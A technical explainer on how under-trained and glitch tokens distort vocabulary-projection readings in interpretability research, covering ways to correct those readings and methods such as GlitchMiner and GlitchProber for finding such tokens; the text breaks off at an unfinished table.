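Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens whose scores follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Now move 50 of them to a score of 20. The mean barely changes. The variance rises to about $0.9995 \times 1 + 0.0005 \times 400 \approx 1.2$, and the average fourth power to about $0.9995 \times 3 + 0.0005 \times 160{,}000 \approx 83$. The excess kurtosis becomes

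$$\frac{83}{1.2^2} - 3 \approx 55$$

The 50 tokens make up 0.05% of the vocabulary but contribute about 96% of the sum of fourth powers. The result is the same whether the tokens are 50 words about chemistry or 50 unused tokens that share a direction, so a researcher who relies on kurtosis would take either as a sign of one clean concept. In the earlier example, if ordinary tokens have vectors of length 1 and random directions, the 300 untrained tokens would raise the excess kurtosis of GPT-2 small's scores from zero to about 12.

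Neurons tied to real concepts do tend to have high kurtosis. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) compared random neurons with neurons from the same layers that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The typical concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo 7B.

They also measured kurtosis during the training of OLMo 2 7B. It started near zero and rose sharply early in training, which they took as evidence that it reflects learned structure rather than an artefact. The rise does rule out an artefact of the random starting weights. But in Yu and colleagues' experiment, the embeddings of rare tokens also separated from the rest early in training, so under-trained tokens could have contributed to the rise.

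### A search that kept finding glitch tokens

Avrahamy and colleagues built a method called ROTATE on this statistic. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and ROTATE is meant to split a neuron's weight vector into directions, each of which represents one concept. It needs only the model's weights, whereas an SAE needs a large collection of activations.

Starting from a weight vector $w$, ROTATE searches for a vector $v$ of the same length whose token scores have high kurtosis. It minimizes

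$$-\lambda \log(1+\text{Kurt}(z)) + 1 - \cos(w,v)$$

where $z$ contains the scores of $v$ for every token and $\lambda$ sets the importance of kurtosis. The cosine term keeps $v$ close to the original neuron. After finding a direction, ROTATE masks the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that they no longer count, and searches again. It does this 50 times for each weight vector and calls the resulting directions "vocabulary channels".

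The experiments used 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. A language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and the texts that activated it most. Faithfulness measured how often texts written to match a description activated the neuron significantly more than other texts did. Completeness measured how often a language model, given a text that activated the neuron, picked the right description from five. Each cell in the table gives the results for the two layers.

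| Method | Faithfulness, Llama | Faithfulness, Gemma | Completeness, Llama | Completeness, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 71%, 58% | 46%, 47% | 55%, 49% | 55%, 60% |
| SAE features, Neuronpedia labels | 45%, 41% | 33%, 35% | 44%, 41% | 42%, 49% |
| SAE features, labels from tokens and texts | 49%, 46% | 34%, 37% | 40%, 40% | 36%, 42% |
| Random | 25%, 20% | 17%, 24% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |

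ROTATE did better than both SAE methods in every column. When Avrahamy and colleagues removed a channel from a neuron's output vector and had the model put the vector into words, that channel's tokens appeared 87–90% less often, whereas removing a different channel made them appear 14–24% more often on average.

They then combined the channel descriptions into descriptions of whole neurons in Llama. A language model judged which of two descriptions better explained a text that activated the neuron. On texts with moderately strong activations, ROTATE's descriptions won 63–69% of comparisons with those from the best method based only on activating texts. On texts with the strongest activations, ROTATE performed about as well as a method that combined activating texts with ordinary token lists.

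Avrahamy and colleagues report that, without masking, the search "frequently converges" to glitch tokens, which they describe as under-trained tokens with extreme vector lengths. They prevented this by masking known glitch tokens from the start, but they do not say how often the search converged to them or how much worse the results were without the mask.

The formula shows why the search was so easily misled. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the lowest setting tried, raising the excess kurtosis from 0 to 55 improves the objective by about 0.40. Turning the vector away from the neuron until their cosine similarity falls to 0.9 lowers it by only 0.10. The turned vector can have a component of 0.44 in any direction perpendicular to the neuron. If the untrained tokens share that direction, the scores of the 300 tokens from the earlier example each rise by about 1.3, which is 36 times the typical score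 of an ordinary token. The search can therefore reach these tokens from an unrelated neuron.

The direction that untrained vectors share could have the same effect as extreme length, even in a model where these vectors have ordinary lengths, because many tokens would become outliers together. Avrahamy and colleagues did not test the two causes separately.

A search for high kurtosis is much more vulnerable to under-trained tokens than a simple list of token scores for a fixed direction, because the search changes the direction until it finds outliers. The frequent failures of ROTATE's search therefore don't show that ordinary lists fail as often.

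Ordinary lists of top tokens also have weaknesses. Avrahamy and colleagues tested a simpler method on 20 neurons in Gemma. It repeatedly took the top 50 tokens from each neuron's own projection and masked them. The method scored 10% on faithfulness and 4% on completeness, well below the 20% expected from guessing. Under-trained tokens could be part of the reason, but the test did not isolate their effect.

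### Rare spellings mistaken for common text

Abnormal vectors can also mislead researchers who use the unembedding matrix to learn about a model's training data. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the unembedding matrix in each of three models. Miyashita then listed the 20 tokens with the highest scores in each direction.

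In Gemma 2 2B, the strongest direction was almost four times as strong as the next. Its top tokens were English words and fragments spelled with the long s (ſ), a letter that printers stopped using around 1800. Their vectors were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88. Miyashita concluded that Gemma's training data contained a substantial amount of old printed text.

The tokens may instead dominate the strongest direction because they were rare in the model's training data. Gemma 2 ties its embeddings, and in tied models trained with Adam, rare tokens tend to have long vectors that point the same way. The long-s entries suggest that the tokenizer's training data contained old texts, but the model's training data may have contained few of them.

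Untrained tokens may also explain some of the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Korean characters dominated several of its most coherent directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.62–0.66. Miyashita attributed this to a large volume of Korean training text that the model had not connected with meaning. But Alibaba had added Korean syllables to Qwen's vocabulary that never occur in normal text, and such untrained tokens should also have similar vectors.

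Miyashita analysed only the weights, which is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Asking the models to repeat the tokens would help. If Gemma was trained on a lot of text with the long s, it should be able to copy most of these entries.

### Odd tokens can have other causes

A strange token can appear in a list without being under-trained. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) studies a one-layer model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The model has to fit thousands of connections between tokens into 256-dimensional vectors, so some connections are side effects of others.

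In one example, the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the correct next token is "E", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this connection only makes the model's predictions worse. Other parts of the model outweigh it, and its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most influential connections from "IN". The strange result comes from the pair of tokens, and nothing suggests that "utions" is rare in general.

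Features showed the same problem. One responded mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its strongest connections were to tokens in Arabic script. Another, for Chinese text, had sensible strongest connections, to Chinese punctuation and the first bytes of Chinese characters. The study concludes that strength does not reliably show which connections help the model most, although strong connections are not inherently misleading. Removing every under-trained token from a list of the strongest connections would therefore still leave some misleading entries.

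### How many feature labels are affected?

Under-trained tokens can distort readings of a model's features, and they have disrupted at least one interpretability method. No study appears to have counted how many published feature labels are wrong because of them.

Many feature labels are produced without the token lists, so abnormal output embeddings cannot distort them through those lists. For example, GPT-4 wrote the Neuronpedia labels that Avrahamy and colleagues used, based on the texts that most activated each feature. But people who look at a feature on Neuronpedia do see the token lists, and other labelling methods give them to a language model.

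The ROTATE experiments allow a rough comparison because they describe the same SAE features both ways. The labels made from token lists and texts were 1–5 percentage points more faithful than the Neuronpedia labels but 1–7 points less complete, so adding token lists did not make the labels consistently worse. However, the two sets of labels came from different procedures, so the token lists may not explain the differences. The experiments also did not test whether the token lists contained under-trained tokens.

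Researchers could start by counting the features that have known under-trained tokens among their top ten. That would give an upper limit on the number of labels these tokens could have distorted. To find out how many labels are wrong, they would have to remove the tokens, label the features again and test both sets of labels on new text.

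## How can a reading be corrected for them?

Researchers can leave under-trained tokens out of a token list or adjust the output embeddings before calculating the scores. Both methods can remove real information along with the distortion.

### Masking tokens

Masking deletes chosen tokens from the ranking, so the tokens below them move up. The safest rows to delete are those that represent no token, which developers often add to the unembedding matrix so that its size suits the hardware. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), a study of neurons in Alibaba's QwQ-32B, used only the 151,669 rows that correspond to vocabulary entries. This removes no vocabulary entries, so it probably leaves in the archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that Alibaba added to its vocabulary.

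To mask real entries, researchers need a list of tokens, such as the known glitch tokens that Avrahamy and colleagues masked in ROTATE. Any under-trained token missing from the list stays in the ranking, and masking also removes listed tokens where they are informative. For example, several of GPT-2's glitch tokens come from the code of Kerbal Space Program. If GPT-2 had a feature for that code, masking would remove these tokens from the feature's ranking, even though they would belong at the top.

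Masking also leaves the scores of the other tokens unchanged. If a feature has no strong effect on any ordinary token, masking replaces a list of odd tokens with a list of familiar words that are just as uninformative about the feature. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the scores and the number of masked tokens with the list.

### Centering and normalizing

Centering subtracts the average output embedding $\mu$ from every output embedding. For a feature with direction $d$, the score of token $i$ becomes

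$$(u_i-\mu)\cdot d = s_i - \mu\cdot d$$

The last term is the same for every token, so the order of the tokens, the gaps between their scores and the kurtosis don't change. The model's probabilities don't change either, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Centering alone therefore cannot remove an under-trained token from an ordinary list of top tokens. It matters only if the next step uses the lengths or angles of the vectors.

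Normalization divides each output embedding by its length:

$$\frac{u_i\cdot d}{\lVert u_i\rVert} = \lVert d\rVert\cos\theta_i$$

Dividing each score by the length of the token's vector removes the advantage of long vectors. The score of an under-trained token with a vector of length 3 falls from 0.36 to 0.12, while an ordinary token with a vector of length 1 keeps its score of 0.30.

However, the model does not divide by these lengths when it calculates logits. Suppose two tokens have logits of 5 and 3, and output embeddings of length 1 and 3. The first token is about 7 times as likely as the second. Normalization changes the logits to 5 and 1, which would make the first token about 55 times as likely. A normalized list therefore shows which tokens align best with a feature, but not which logits the feature changes most.

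Normalization can also add errors. It enlarges very short vectors, so a token can rank high even though the feature hardly affects its logit. It also leaves the vectors' directions unchanged, so untrained tokens that share a direction still get similar scores. If a feature has a component of 0.1 along that direction, normalization lowers their scores to about 0.10, well below a related word at 0.30. If the component is 0.44, as ROTATE's search could produce, their scores are about 0.44 even after normalization, and they fill the top of the list.

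### Vector lengths in GPT-2 small

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, tested both adjustments on GPT-2 small. They wanted to describe each attention head by the tokens most closely related to its weights. Each set of a head's weights covers a 64-dimensional subspace of the model's 768 dimensions. They projected every output embedding onto this subspace and used the length of the result as the token's score. With both adjustments, the score is

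$$\left\lVert P\,\frac{u_i-\mu}{\lVert u_i-\mu\rVert}\right\rVert$$

where $P$ is the projection. The score is 1 for a vector inside the subspace and about 0.29 for a random one. Because the score is a length, centering can change the ranking here.

To compare the adjustments, Yamagiwa and colleagues assumed that tokens the model rarely generates are less interpretable. GPT-2's last normalization adds a fixed vector $b$ to every hidden state, which adds $u_i \cdot b$ to each token's logit regardless of the input. They used this amount as the token's baseline. Tokens with lower baselines tend to be less likely.

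They plotted each vocabulary token's baseline against the length of its output embedding and labelled 141 glitch tokens, using a list they credit to Rumbelow and Watkins. Tokens with longer embeddings had lower baselines. Many of the longest embeddings belonged to rare tokens, including glitch tokens, but some glitch tokens had short ones.

Part of this correlation is automatic. The average cosine similarity between an output embedding and $b$ was −0.225, so a longer vector tends to have a lower baseline. Centering changed the average similarity to 0.001, which removed most of this effect, but the correlation weakened only slightly. The centered result is therefore better evidence that long vectors belong to unlikely tokens.

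Yamagiwa and colleagues then measured how strongly a token's vector length was related to its score, averaging over the weights of all 144 heads.

| Adjustment | Rank correlation between length and score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Centering | 0.61 |
| Normalization | −0.39 |
| Centering, then normalization | −0.15 |

Without normalization, long vectors usually had high scores. Normalization alone reversed the relationship, and centering first left only a weak one.

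Yamagiwa and colleagues recommend centering the output embeddings before normalizing them, because the embeddings share a large common component (their average cosine similarity to their mean is 0.518). Suppose, for example, that the mean is (3, 0), $b$ is (−1, 0), and two tokens have the vectors (3, 1) and (6, 2). Their baselines are −3 and −6. Normalizing first turns both vectors into (0.95, 0.32), so later centering cannot separate them. Centering first gives (0, 1) and (3, 2), which normalize to (0, 1) and (0.83, 0.55). The baselines are then 0 and −0.83, so the second token is still less likely. In GPT-2 small, the baselines before and after normalization were almost uncorrelated without centering, but centering made them strongly correlated.

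This supports the recommended order as a way to preserve information about how likely tokens are. It is weaker evidence that the resulting lists are easier to interpret, because a rare technical term can be very informative. The procedure can also favour some glitch tokens. In GPT-2 small, " TheNitrome" is less than half as far from the centroid as the average token, so scaling the centered vectors to equal length more than doubles its relative influence. In GPT-2 XL, it is farther away than average, so its relative influence falls.

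### Query Lens and indirect effects

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, give another reason why token lists can be unreadable. Vocabulary projection measures only a feature's direct effect on the logits, but later layers also read the feature and change their own outputs in response. Query Lens adds these indirect effects. For a feature $v$ in layer $l$, the scores are

$$s = W_U\left[\prod_{k>l}(I+J_k)\right]v$$

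where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The formula is simplified: $J_k$ describes how the output of layer $k$ responds to a small change in its input, and the identity matrix $I$ passes the feature on unchanged. If every $J_k$ were zero, the result would be the ordinary vocabulary projection. A second version works backwards from the feature to the input embeddings to find the input tokens that would activate it most.

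In one example, the ordinary token list for a feature included "anwhile", "theless" and "pie". Query Lens gave "Everest", "summit", "GoPro", "Leica" and "film", which suggested a feature for travel documentaries. In the ordinary list, "anwhile" and "theless" look like fragments that BPE leaves behind when it builds "meanwhile" and "nevertheless", and they may have ranked high partly because of their output embeddings.

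Query Lens does not correct that problem on the output side, because it still multiplies by the original unembedding matrix. On the input side, it subtracts the current token's embedding from every other token's embedding and scales the differences to equal length, which removes the advantage of long vectors. But if weight decay has shrunk the untrained tokens' input embeddings almost to zero, their differences all point directly away from the current token's embedding, so they get nearly the same score. The four models in the main experiments use tied embeddings, so those experiments would not reveal this effect.

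### Lenses that depend on their training text

Some newer lenses use sample texts to fit a conversion from a middle layer's hidden state to one that the unembedding matrix can decode. A Jacobian lens does this by averaging the effects of the later layers over many texts. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Readout Prism* that the choice of texts can change the result. They fitted one lens on English and one on Chinese, then applied both to the same hidden states. For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave 伦敦, the city's Chinese name.

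To compare such readings, He and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output embeddings. It represents each embedding as a sum of shared features, so a token's logit can be split into contributions from these features. After a sentence about a software crash, for example, "bug" had a logit 20.37 higher than "insect". The features' contributions to this difference added up to 20.43, which was 0.06 too high. The largest contributions came from several features for software defects.

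The same feature made the largest contribution for "London" and 伦敦. The table shows how often this happened over 80 prompts, or 90 for the English and German pair. The ranges cover four layers, and each lens was fitted on 100 texts.

| Model and lenses | Different top token | Same largest feature |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, English and Chinese | 51–80% | 26–75% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, English and German | 29–80% | 36–81% |
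| Ministral 3 8B, English and Chinese | 64–100% | 44–78% |
| Ministral 3 8B, two English lenses | 1–8% | 96–99% |
| Ministral 3 8B, two Chinese lenses | 2–10% | 84–99% |

An earlier summary of *Sparse Readout Prism* reported the same largest feature for 77 of 80 prompts. The newer figures are lower and vary greatly between layers. When the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens, the largest feature matched in 44% of cases on Qwen and 60–61% on Ministral.

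Sparse Readout Prism makes readings less dependent on the texts used to fit a lens, but it does not remove the effect of abnormal output embeddings. It centers and normalizes the embeddings while learning the features, but the contributions have to add up to the real logit, so it then restores the original lengths and a long vector keeps its high score.

Examples from He and colleagues show how many odd tokens can remain. In Ministral's early layers, the ordinary logit lens often gave fragments such as "uncomfort", "immunohist" and "Eisenh", apparently from "uncomfortable", "immunohistochemistry" and "Eisenhower". These resemble under-trained merge fragments, but confirming that would require counting their occurrences in the training data or running a repetition test.

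Common tokens can distort readings too. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to vectors that represent whole texts and found mostly frequent words with little meaning. Its remedy, EmbedFilter, removes the directions that affect the logits most and least. Removing them changed the logits of frequent tokens much more than those of rare ones, so EmbedFilter does not correct for under-trained tokens.

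### Features that act on token frequency

The argument against automatic correction is that some parts of a model do act on rare tokens as a group. A model with no information about the next token does best by giving each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that models' predictions are closer to these frequencies when the models are less confident, and identifies neurons that move the predictions towards or away from them. For five of these neurons, blocking changes along the token-frequency direction reduced their effect on the model's loss.

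A neuron that moves predictions away from overall token frequencies raises rare tokens relative to common ones, so under-trained tokens may fill its list of top-scoring tokens. Masking them would hide the neuron's function, which a plot of every token's score against its frequency would show.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious case in Gemma 2 2B, involving "dense" features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. Some were closely aligned with the ten directions that affect the logits least, and the tokens they promoted were typically under-trained. These aligned features made up about 0.4% of all features in layer 25 but 40% of the dense ones.

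Some of these features control how confident the model is without favouring any particular token. Before Gemma calculates its logits, it rescales the hidden state to a standard length. Suppose the part of the hidden state that affects the logits has length 3, and a feature adds a part of length 4 at right angles to it, making the total length 5. If the standard length is 1, rescaling leaves the part that affects the logits with length 0.6, instead of the 1 it would have without the feature. A logit gap of 5 between two tokens then becomes a gap of 3, so the first token is about 20 times as likely as the second instead of about 150 times.

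Sun and colleagues tested this by removing such features and measuring entropy, which is higher when a model's predictions are more spread out. Removing some of the features changed entropy much more than removing 50 randomly chosen features did. Removing one pair lowered entropy, as the explanation predicts, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers kept the rescaling factor fixed. Removing others had almost no effect, so a list of under-trained tokens does not by itself show that a feature controls confidence.

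None of the corrections to a token list would reveal this function, because the function works through the length of the hidden state. EmbedFilter would remove most of such a feature, because it deletes the directions that affect the logits least.

### Telling an artifact from a function

Researchers sometimes use token lists as explanations without further tests. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), for instance, treats a feature's top 20 tokens as a faithful description of its role. *VASAE* (2026) is more cautious, distinguishing among what researchers can read from a feature, the feature's role in the model's computation, and the effect of changing it.

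The texts that activate a feature provide independent evidence of what it represents, because researchers can find them without the unembedding matrix. If the top tokens are odd but the texts all concern medieval history, the feature probably represents medieval history and the token list is misleading. Even if the texts have nothing in common either, the feature may still have a function. Sun and colleagues, for example, found their confidence features hard to interpret from the tokens that activated them.

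Ablation tests whether the model uses a feature by removing it from the hidden state. Removing a feature that controls confidence may not change the most likely token, so researchers need to check entropy as well as the tokens on the list. They also need to let the model continue its computation after the removal. He and colleagues removed features only at the final scoring step, where the predicted contributions closely matched the changes in the logits ($r^2$ of 0.83–0.93). This supports their decomposition of the logits but does not test how later layers use a feature.

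Steering means strengthening a feature and observing how the output changes. Sun and colleagues steered pairs of opposite features in Gemma's middle layers, then asked a language model which feature's activating examples the resulting text resembled. For the most successful pairs, 2–5% of the judgments were "unclear" when the examples came from the same passage, compared with 53–80% when they came from other passages. These features seem to track whatever topics are current in a passage, so no fixed list of words would describe them well. When a feature's reading is a list of under-trained tokens, researchers can check whether steering makes those tokens appear or mainly changes how certain the model is.

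All these tests need a comparison with other directions, because almost any large change to a hidden state affects the output. Token lists need the same comparison. Researchers can project random directions through the same unembedding matrix and count the under-trained tokens among the top ten. Randomly chosen features from the same layer are a stricter control, since real features, unlike random directions, may share a component with the under-trained tokens. If their lists contain just as many under-trained tokens, those tokens are not evidence of what the original feature does.

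## How are under-trained tokens found?

Researchers need a list of under-trained tokens before they can mask them or count them in a ranking. They could make one directly by counting how often each token occurs in the model's training data, but few developers publish that data. Researchers therefore rely on two indirect signs: unusual vectors in the model's weights and failures on simple tasks.

### Sort, score and test

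In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo use both signs. Their method sorts the vocabulary, scores the entries by their vectors, and then tests the most suspicious ones on the model.

Sorting requires only the tokenizer. The software converts each entry to text and tokenizes that text again. If the result isn't the original token, the entry is unreachable. For example, a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits may have an entry for "2023", but it turns that text into four tokens. Entries that contain only part of a character form a separate group, because the software cannot convert them to text. Land and Bartolo leave both groups out of the later steps because it is hard to write a prompt that contains such a token.

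The score depends on whether the model ties its embeddings. If it has separate matrices, the score is the length of the token's input embedding $e_i$:

$$s_i = \lVert e_i\rVert$$

A low value is suspicious because weight decay shrinks the input vectors of tokens that the model never reads.

In a model with tied embeddings, untrained vectors don't shrink to zero, but they do share a direction. Land and Bartolo estimate this direction from a set $R$ of tokens that almost certainly never occurred in training, such as reserved markers or spare rows that match no vocabulary entry. They average the output embeddings of these tokens and measure each token's cosine distance from the average:

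$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j\in R} u_j \qquad\qquad d_i = 1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Suppose the known unused tokens have the vectors (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), so their average is (−3, 0). A token at (−2, 0.2) is a strong candidate because its distance from that average is only about 0.005, while a token at (1, 2) is not, because its distance is about 1.45.

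Neither score has a natural cutoff, so Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% of tokens on the model. They use three prompts that make an ordinary token very easy to predict. The first describes a device that repeats its input and gives about twenty identical examples. The second describes an assistant that answers every question about an unknown phrase in the same way, starting with the phrase itself. The third repeats the token several times in a row. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and Land and Bartolo confirm the tested token as under-trained if its probability never reaches 1% at any of these steps.

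### The check against real training counts

Land and Bartolo checked their method on OLMo v1.7, whose developers supplied the number of times each token occurred in training. The method's scores correlated strongly with these counts over ten orders of magnitude, so they measure how rare a token is and not just whether it is missing from the training data.

They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens, to see what the 2% cutoff had missed.

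| Tokens tested | Number | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious 2% | 993 | 175 | 17.6% |
| All others | 48,582 | 16 | 0.03% |
| Total | 49,575 | 191 | 0.4% |

The top 2% thus contained about 92% of the tokens that a full test confirmed. This is good evidence for the method, but it comes from a single model with relatively few failing tokens. In Qwen1.5 32B, 83% of the tested candidates failed, so there are probably many more failing tokens just below the 2% cutoff.

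Land and Bartolo also compared different ways of scoring tokens: centering the output embeddings, removing their strongest shared direction, and using Euclidean distance instead of cosine distance. The table shows how many of the top 2% of tokens under each score they confirmed as under-trained.

| Model | Cosine distance | Cosine, centered | Cosine, strongest direction removed | Ordinary distance | Input length |
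|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 | – |
| Command R | 306 | 302 | 301 | 309 | – |
| Gemma 2B | 3,161 | 3,310 | 2,889 | 3,052 | – |
| Gemma 7B | 800 | 802 | 797 | 800 | – |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 63 | 54 | 63 | 60 | 53 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 177 | 178 | 177 | 179 | 175 |

No score was consistently better than the others, so the researchers kept the simplest ones. Their list of results by model gives 178 for OLMo, which matches the centered score. The choice of score matters most for Gemma 2B, where more than half of the candidates failed and the cutoff probably excluded many others.

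### Where the scores fail

The length of a token's input embedding helps identify under-trained tokens only if training shrinks unused vectors or leaves them at a low starting value. This measure therefore failed for the first version of OLMo but worked for GPT-NeoX and Pythia. Developers often don't document how they apply weight decay, which causes the shrinking. A plot of all the lengths can help, because under-trained tokens form a separate peak near zero in most models.

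The cosine score requires known unused tokens, which someone has to choose for each model with tied embeddings. Bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8 are a convenient choice, but some tokenizers leave them out. Markers that look unused are less safe, because if one did occur in training, such as the marker for a masked word, including it would pull the average away from the untrained direction.

The length score also misses control tokens that occur only as input, such as Jamba's start-of-text marker. A vocabulary projection uses the output embeddings, so the output scores are more relevant for correcting it, even in a model with separate input and output matrices. The two kinds of score gave almost the same count in OLMo, but the counts could differ more in a model with many input-only tokens.

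The prompts can also lead to well-trained tokens being flagged. A model strongly biased toward English may translate a foreign word instead of repeating it, or it may leave out the space at the start of a token, which produces a different vocabulary entry. The 1% threshold also clears tokens that still cause errors in normal use, because twenty examples make copying much easier than it usually is. Land and Bartolo studied only BPE tokenizers, so the method may work differently with others.

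Comparing the sorting step's results with the scores can also reveal errors in either one. StableLM 2's multi-digit entries should have been unreachable, but a configuration error initially let them pass the tokenizer test. Their embeddings looked untrained, which exposed the error.

### GlitchHunter: looking for clusters

GlitchHunter, developed by Li and colleagues, relies on their observation that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in embedding space. It links tokens with similar embeddings in a graph, divides the graph into clusters, and tests the clusters for glitch tokens. It then repeats the process on the suspicious clusters.

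Li and colleagues tested GlitchHunter on eight open models. They reported that 99.44% of the tokens it flagged were glitch tokens (precision) and that it found 63.20% of all glitch tokens (recall). It used 73% fewer queries and took 80% less time than testing the whole vocabulary.

It did much worse when other researchers tested it. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang and colleagues measured an average recall of 27% on five models, from 11% on Gemma 2B to 44% on Mistral 7B. One likely reason is that only some failing tokens have similar vectors. Untrained tokens cluster because training affects them all in the same way, but a well-trained token that the model merely misspells need not be near them.

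That cannot be the whole explanation. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao et al., 2026) used a much stricter definition of failure, which should favour clustering. Yet of the first 2,000 tokens that GlitchHunter proposed, an average of only 83 met it across ten models. GlitchHunter produces clusters rather than a ranking, so a count of the first 2,000 may not suit it.

### GlitchProber: a classifier on activations

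GlitchProber uses the differences in internal activity that Zhang and colleagues found between glitch and normal tokens. It works as follows:

1. Choose 10% of the vocabulary at random and ask the model to repeat each token.
2. Record the attention weights and MLP activations in selected late layers (19 to 28 of 32 in Llama 2) just before each answer.
3. Compress these measurements to 75 numbers per token, and train a classifier to predict from them whether the model will fail.
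4. Record the same measurements for every remaining token and classify it.
5. Ask the model to repeat each token that the classifier flags, and report only those it gets wrong.

The last step guarantees a precision of 100%, because the final check is also the definition of a glitch token. The informative figure is recall. The paper's abstract gives an average F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

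$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With perfect precision, an F1 of 0.86 means a recall of about 75%. But in the paper's main comparison, GlitchProber had an average recall of 64% and an F1 of 0.78. The 0.86 matches a separate experiment in which Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method. They may have used a larger sample there. On Llama 2, raising the sample from 10% to 30% of the vocabulary increased F1 from 0.82 to 0.85, the same score as in the separate experiment.

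In that experiment, omitting the final check lowered the average F1 from 0.86 to 0.52. The check can only remove tokens from the list, so recall must have been the same in both cases. The F1 formula then gives a precision of about 40% for the classifier alone, so most of the tokens it flagged were ones the model could repeat.

GlitchProber took 89 minutes per model on average, compared with nearly 27 hours for a test of the whole vocabulary. Much of the difference comes from how Zhang and colleagues ran the full test. They set three tasks per token and had the model generate about twenty tokens each time, while GlitchProber processes the prompt once and reads the activations. But a single pass also gives the probability of every possible next token. If the prompt already includes the answer up to the point where the token should appear, one pass is enough to see whether the model would repeat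 the token. This method would test every token directly, without missing any, in about the time GlitchProber needs to collect its measurements.

### GlitchMiner: following the model's uncertainty

Wu and colleagues start from the idea that a model is uncertain about what to write after reading a glitch token. They ask the model to repeat a token $t$ and begin its answer for it, so that the token should come next. They then measure the entropy of the prediction:

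$$H(t) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of vocabulary entry $v$. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is about 0.06. If both have 50%, it is about 0.69.

To avoid computing the entropy for every token, GlitchMiner moves through the embedding space. It starts at the token with the shortest embedding and takes that token's 32 nearest neighbours. It estimates their entropies from the gradient at the current token $c$, which shows how the entropy would change if the embedding moved slightly:

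$$\hat H(t) = H(c) + \nabla H(c)\cdot(e_t - e_c)$$

It then tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimates, moves to the one whose actual entropy is highest, and repeats. The estimate is accurate only for small movements, so the search has to stay among close neighbours. Without this restriction, the search found far fewer glitch tokens.

Wu and colleagues compared GlitchMiner with Land and Bartolo's method, which they describe as a search for short embeddings. They counted how many glitch tokens each method found among the first 1,000 and the first 2,000 tokens it tested. A token counts as a glitch if the model fails to make it the top prediction after each of three different prompts.

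| Model | Short embeddings, first 1,000 | GlitchMiner, first 1,000 | Short embeddings, first 2,000 | GlitchMiner, first 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 664 | 568 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 319 | 186 | 532 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 623 | 775 | 983 | 1,089 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 110 | 219 | 130 | 302 |
| Average of ten models | 554 | 612 | 886 | 980 |

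GlitchMiner found 10.7% more glitch tokens on average among the first 2,000. Without Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, where it did best, its average advantage across the other eight models is 5%. The comparison may also be unfair for the Gemma models, which have tied embeddings. Land and Bartolo recommend the cosine score instead of length for such models.

The results for Llama 2 7B suggest that the two methods find partly different kinds of tokens. GlitchMiner found at least 346 failing tokens that were not among the 2,000 with the shortest embeddings. Many of these glitch tokens may not be under-trained. They probably occurred in training often enough to have normal embeddings, and the model fails on them for other reasons.

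Entropy is also an imperfect guide because it is low when a model is confidently wrong, as ChatGPT was about " SolidGoldMagikarp". GlitchMiner can still find such a token if it is among the eight best neighbours at some point, but the objective doesn't direct the search toward it. Because the search stops after a fixed number of tests, its results don't show how many glitch tokens remain. For Qwen2.5, 893 of the tokens ranked 1,001 to 2,000 by shortest embedding still failed, so the total must be close to the 2,000 tested or well above it.

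### GlitchQuiz: testing every entry

The simplest way to avoid missing under-trained tokens is to test the whole vocabulary. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, presented at the USENIX Security conference, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe GlitchQuiz, which asks a model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. They report that it finds more glitch tokens than earlier methods.

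In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues score these tests by whether the model repeats the string exactly, spells the characters in the right order, and gives the correct number. Testing Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 entries takes about 385,000 prompts.

Testing every token removes the risk of searching in the wrong place, but the result then depends entirely on the tests. *GlitchPatch* reports a separate count for each definition, so readers can compare two models with the same vocabulary.

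| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
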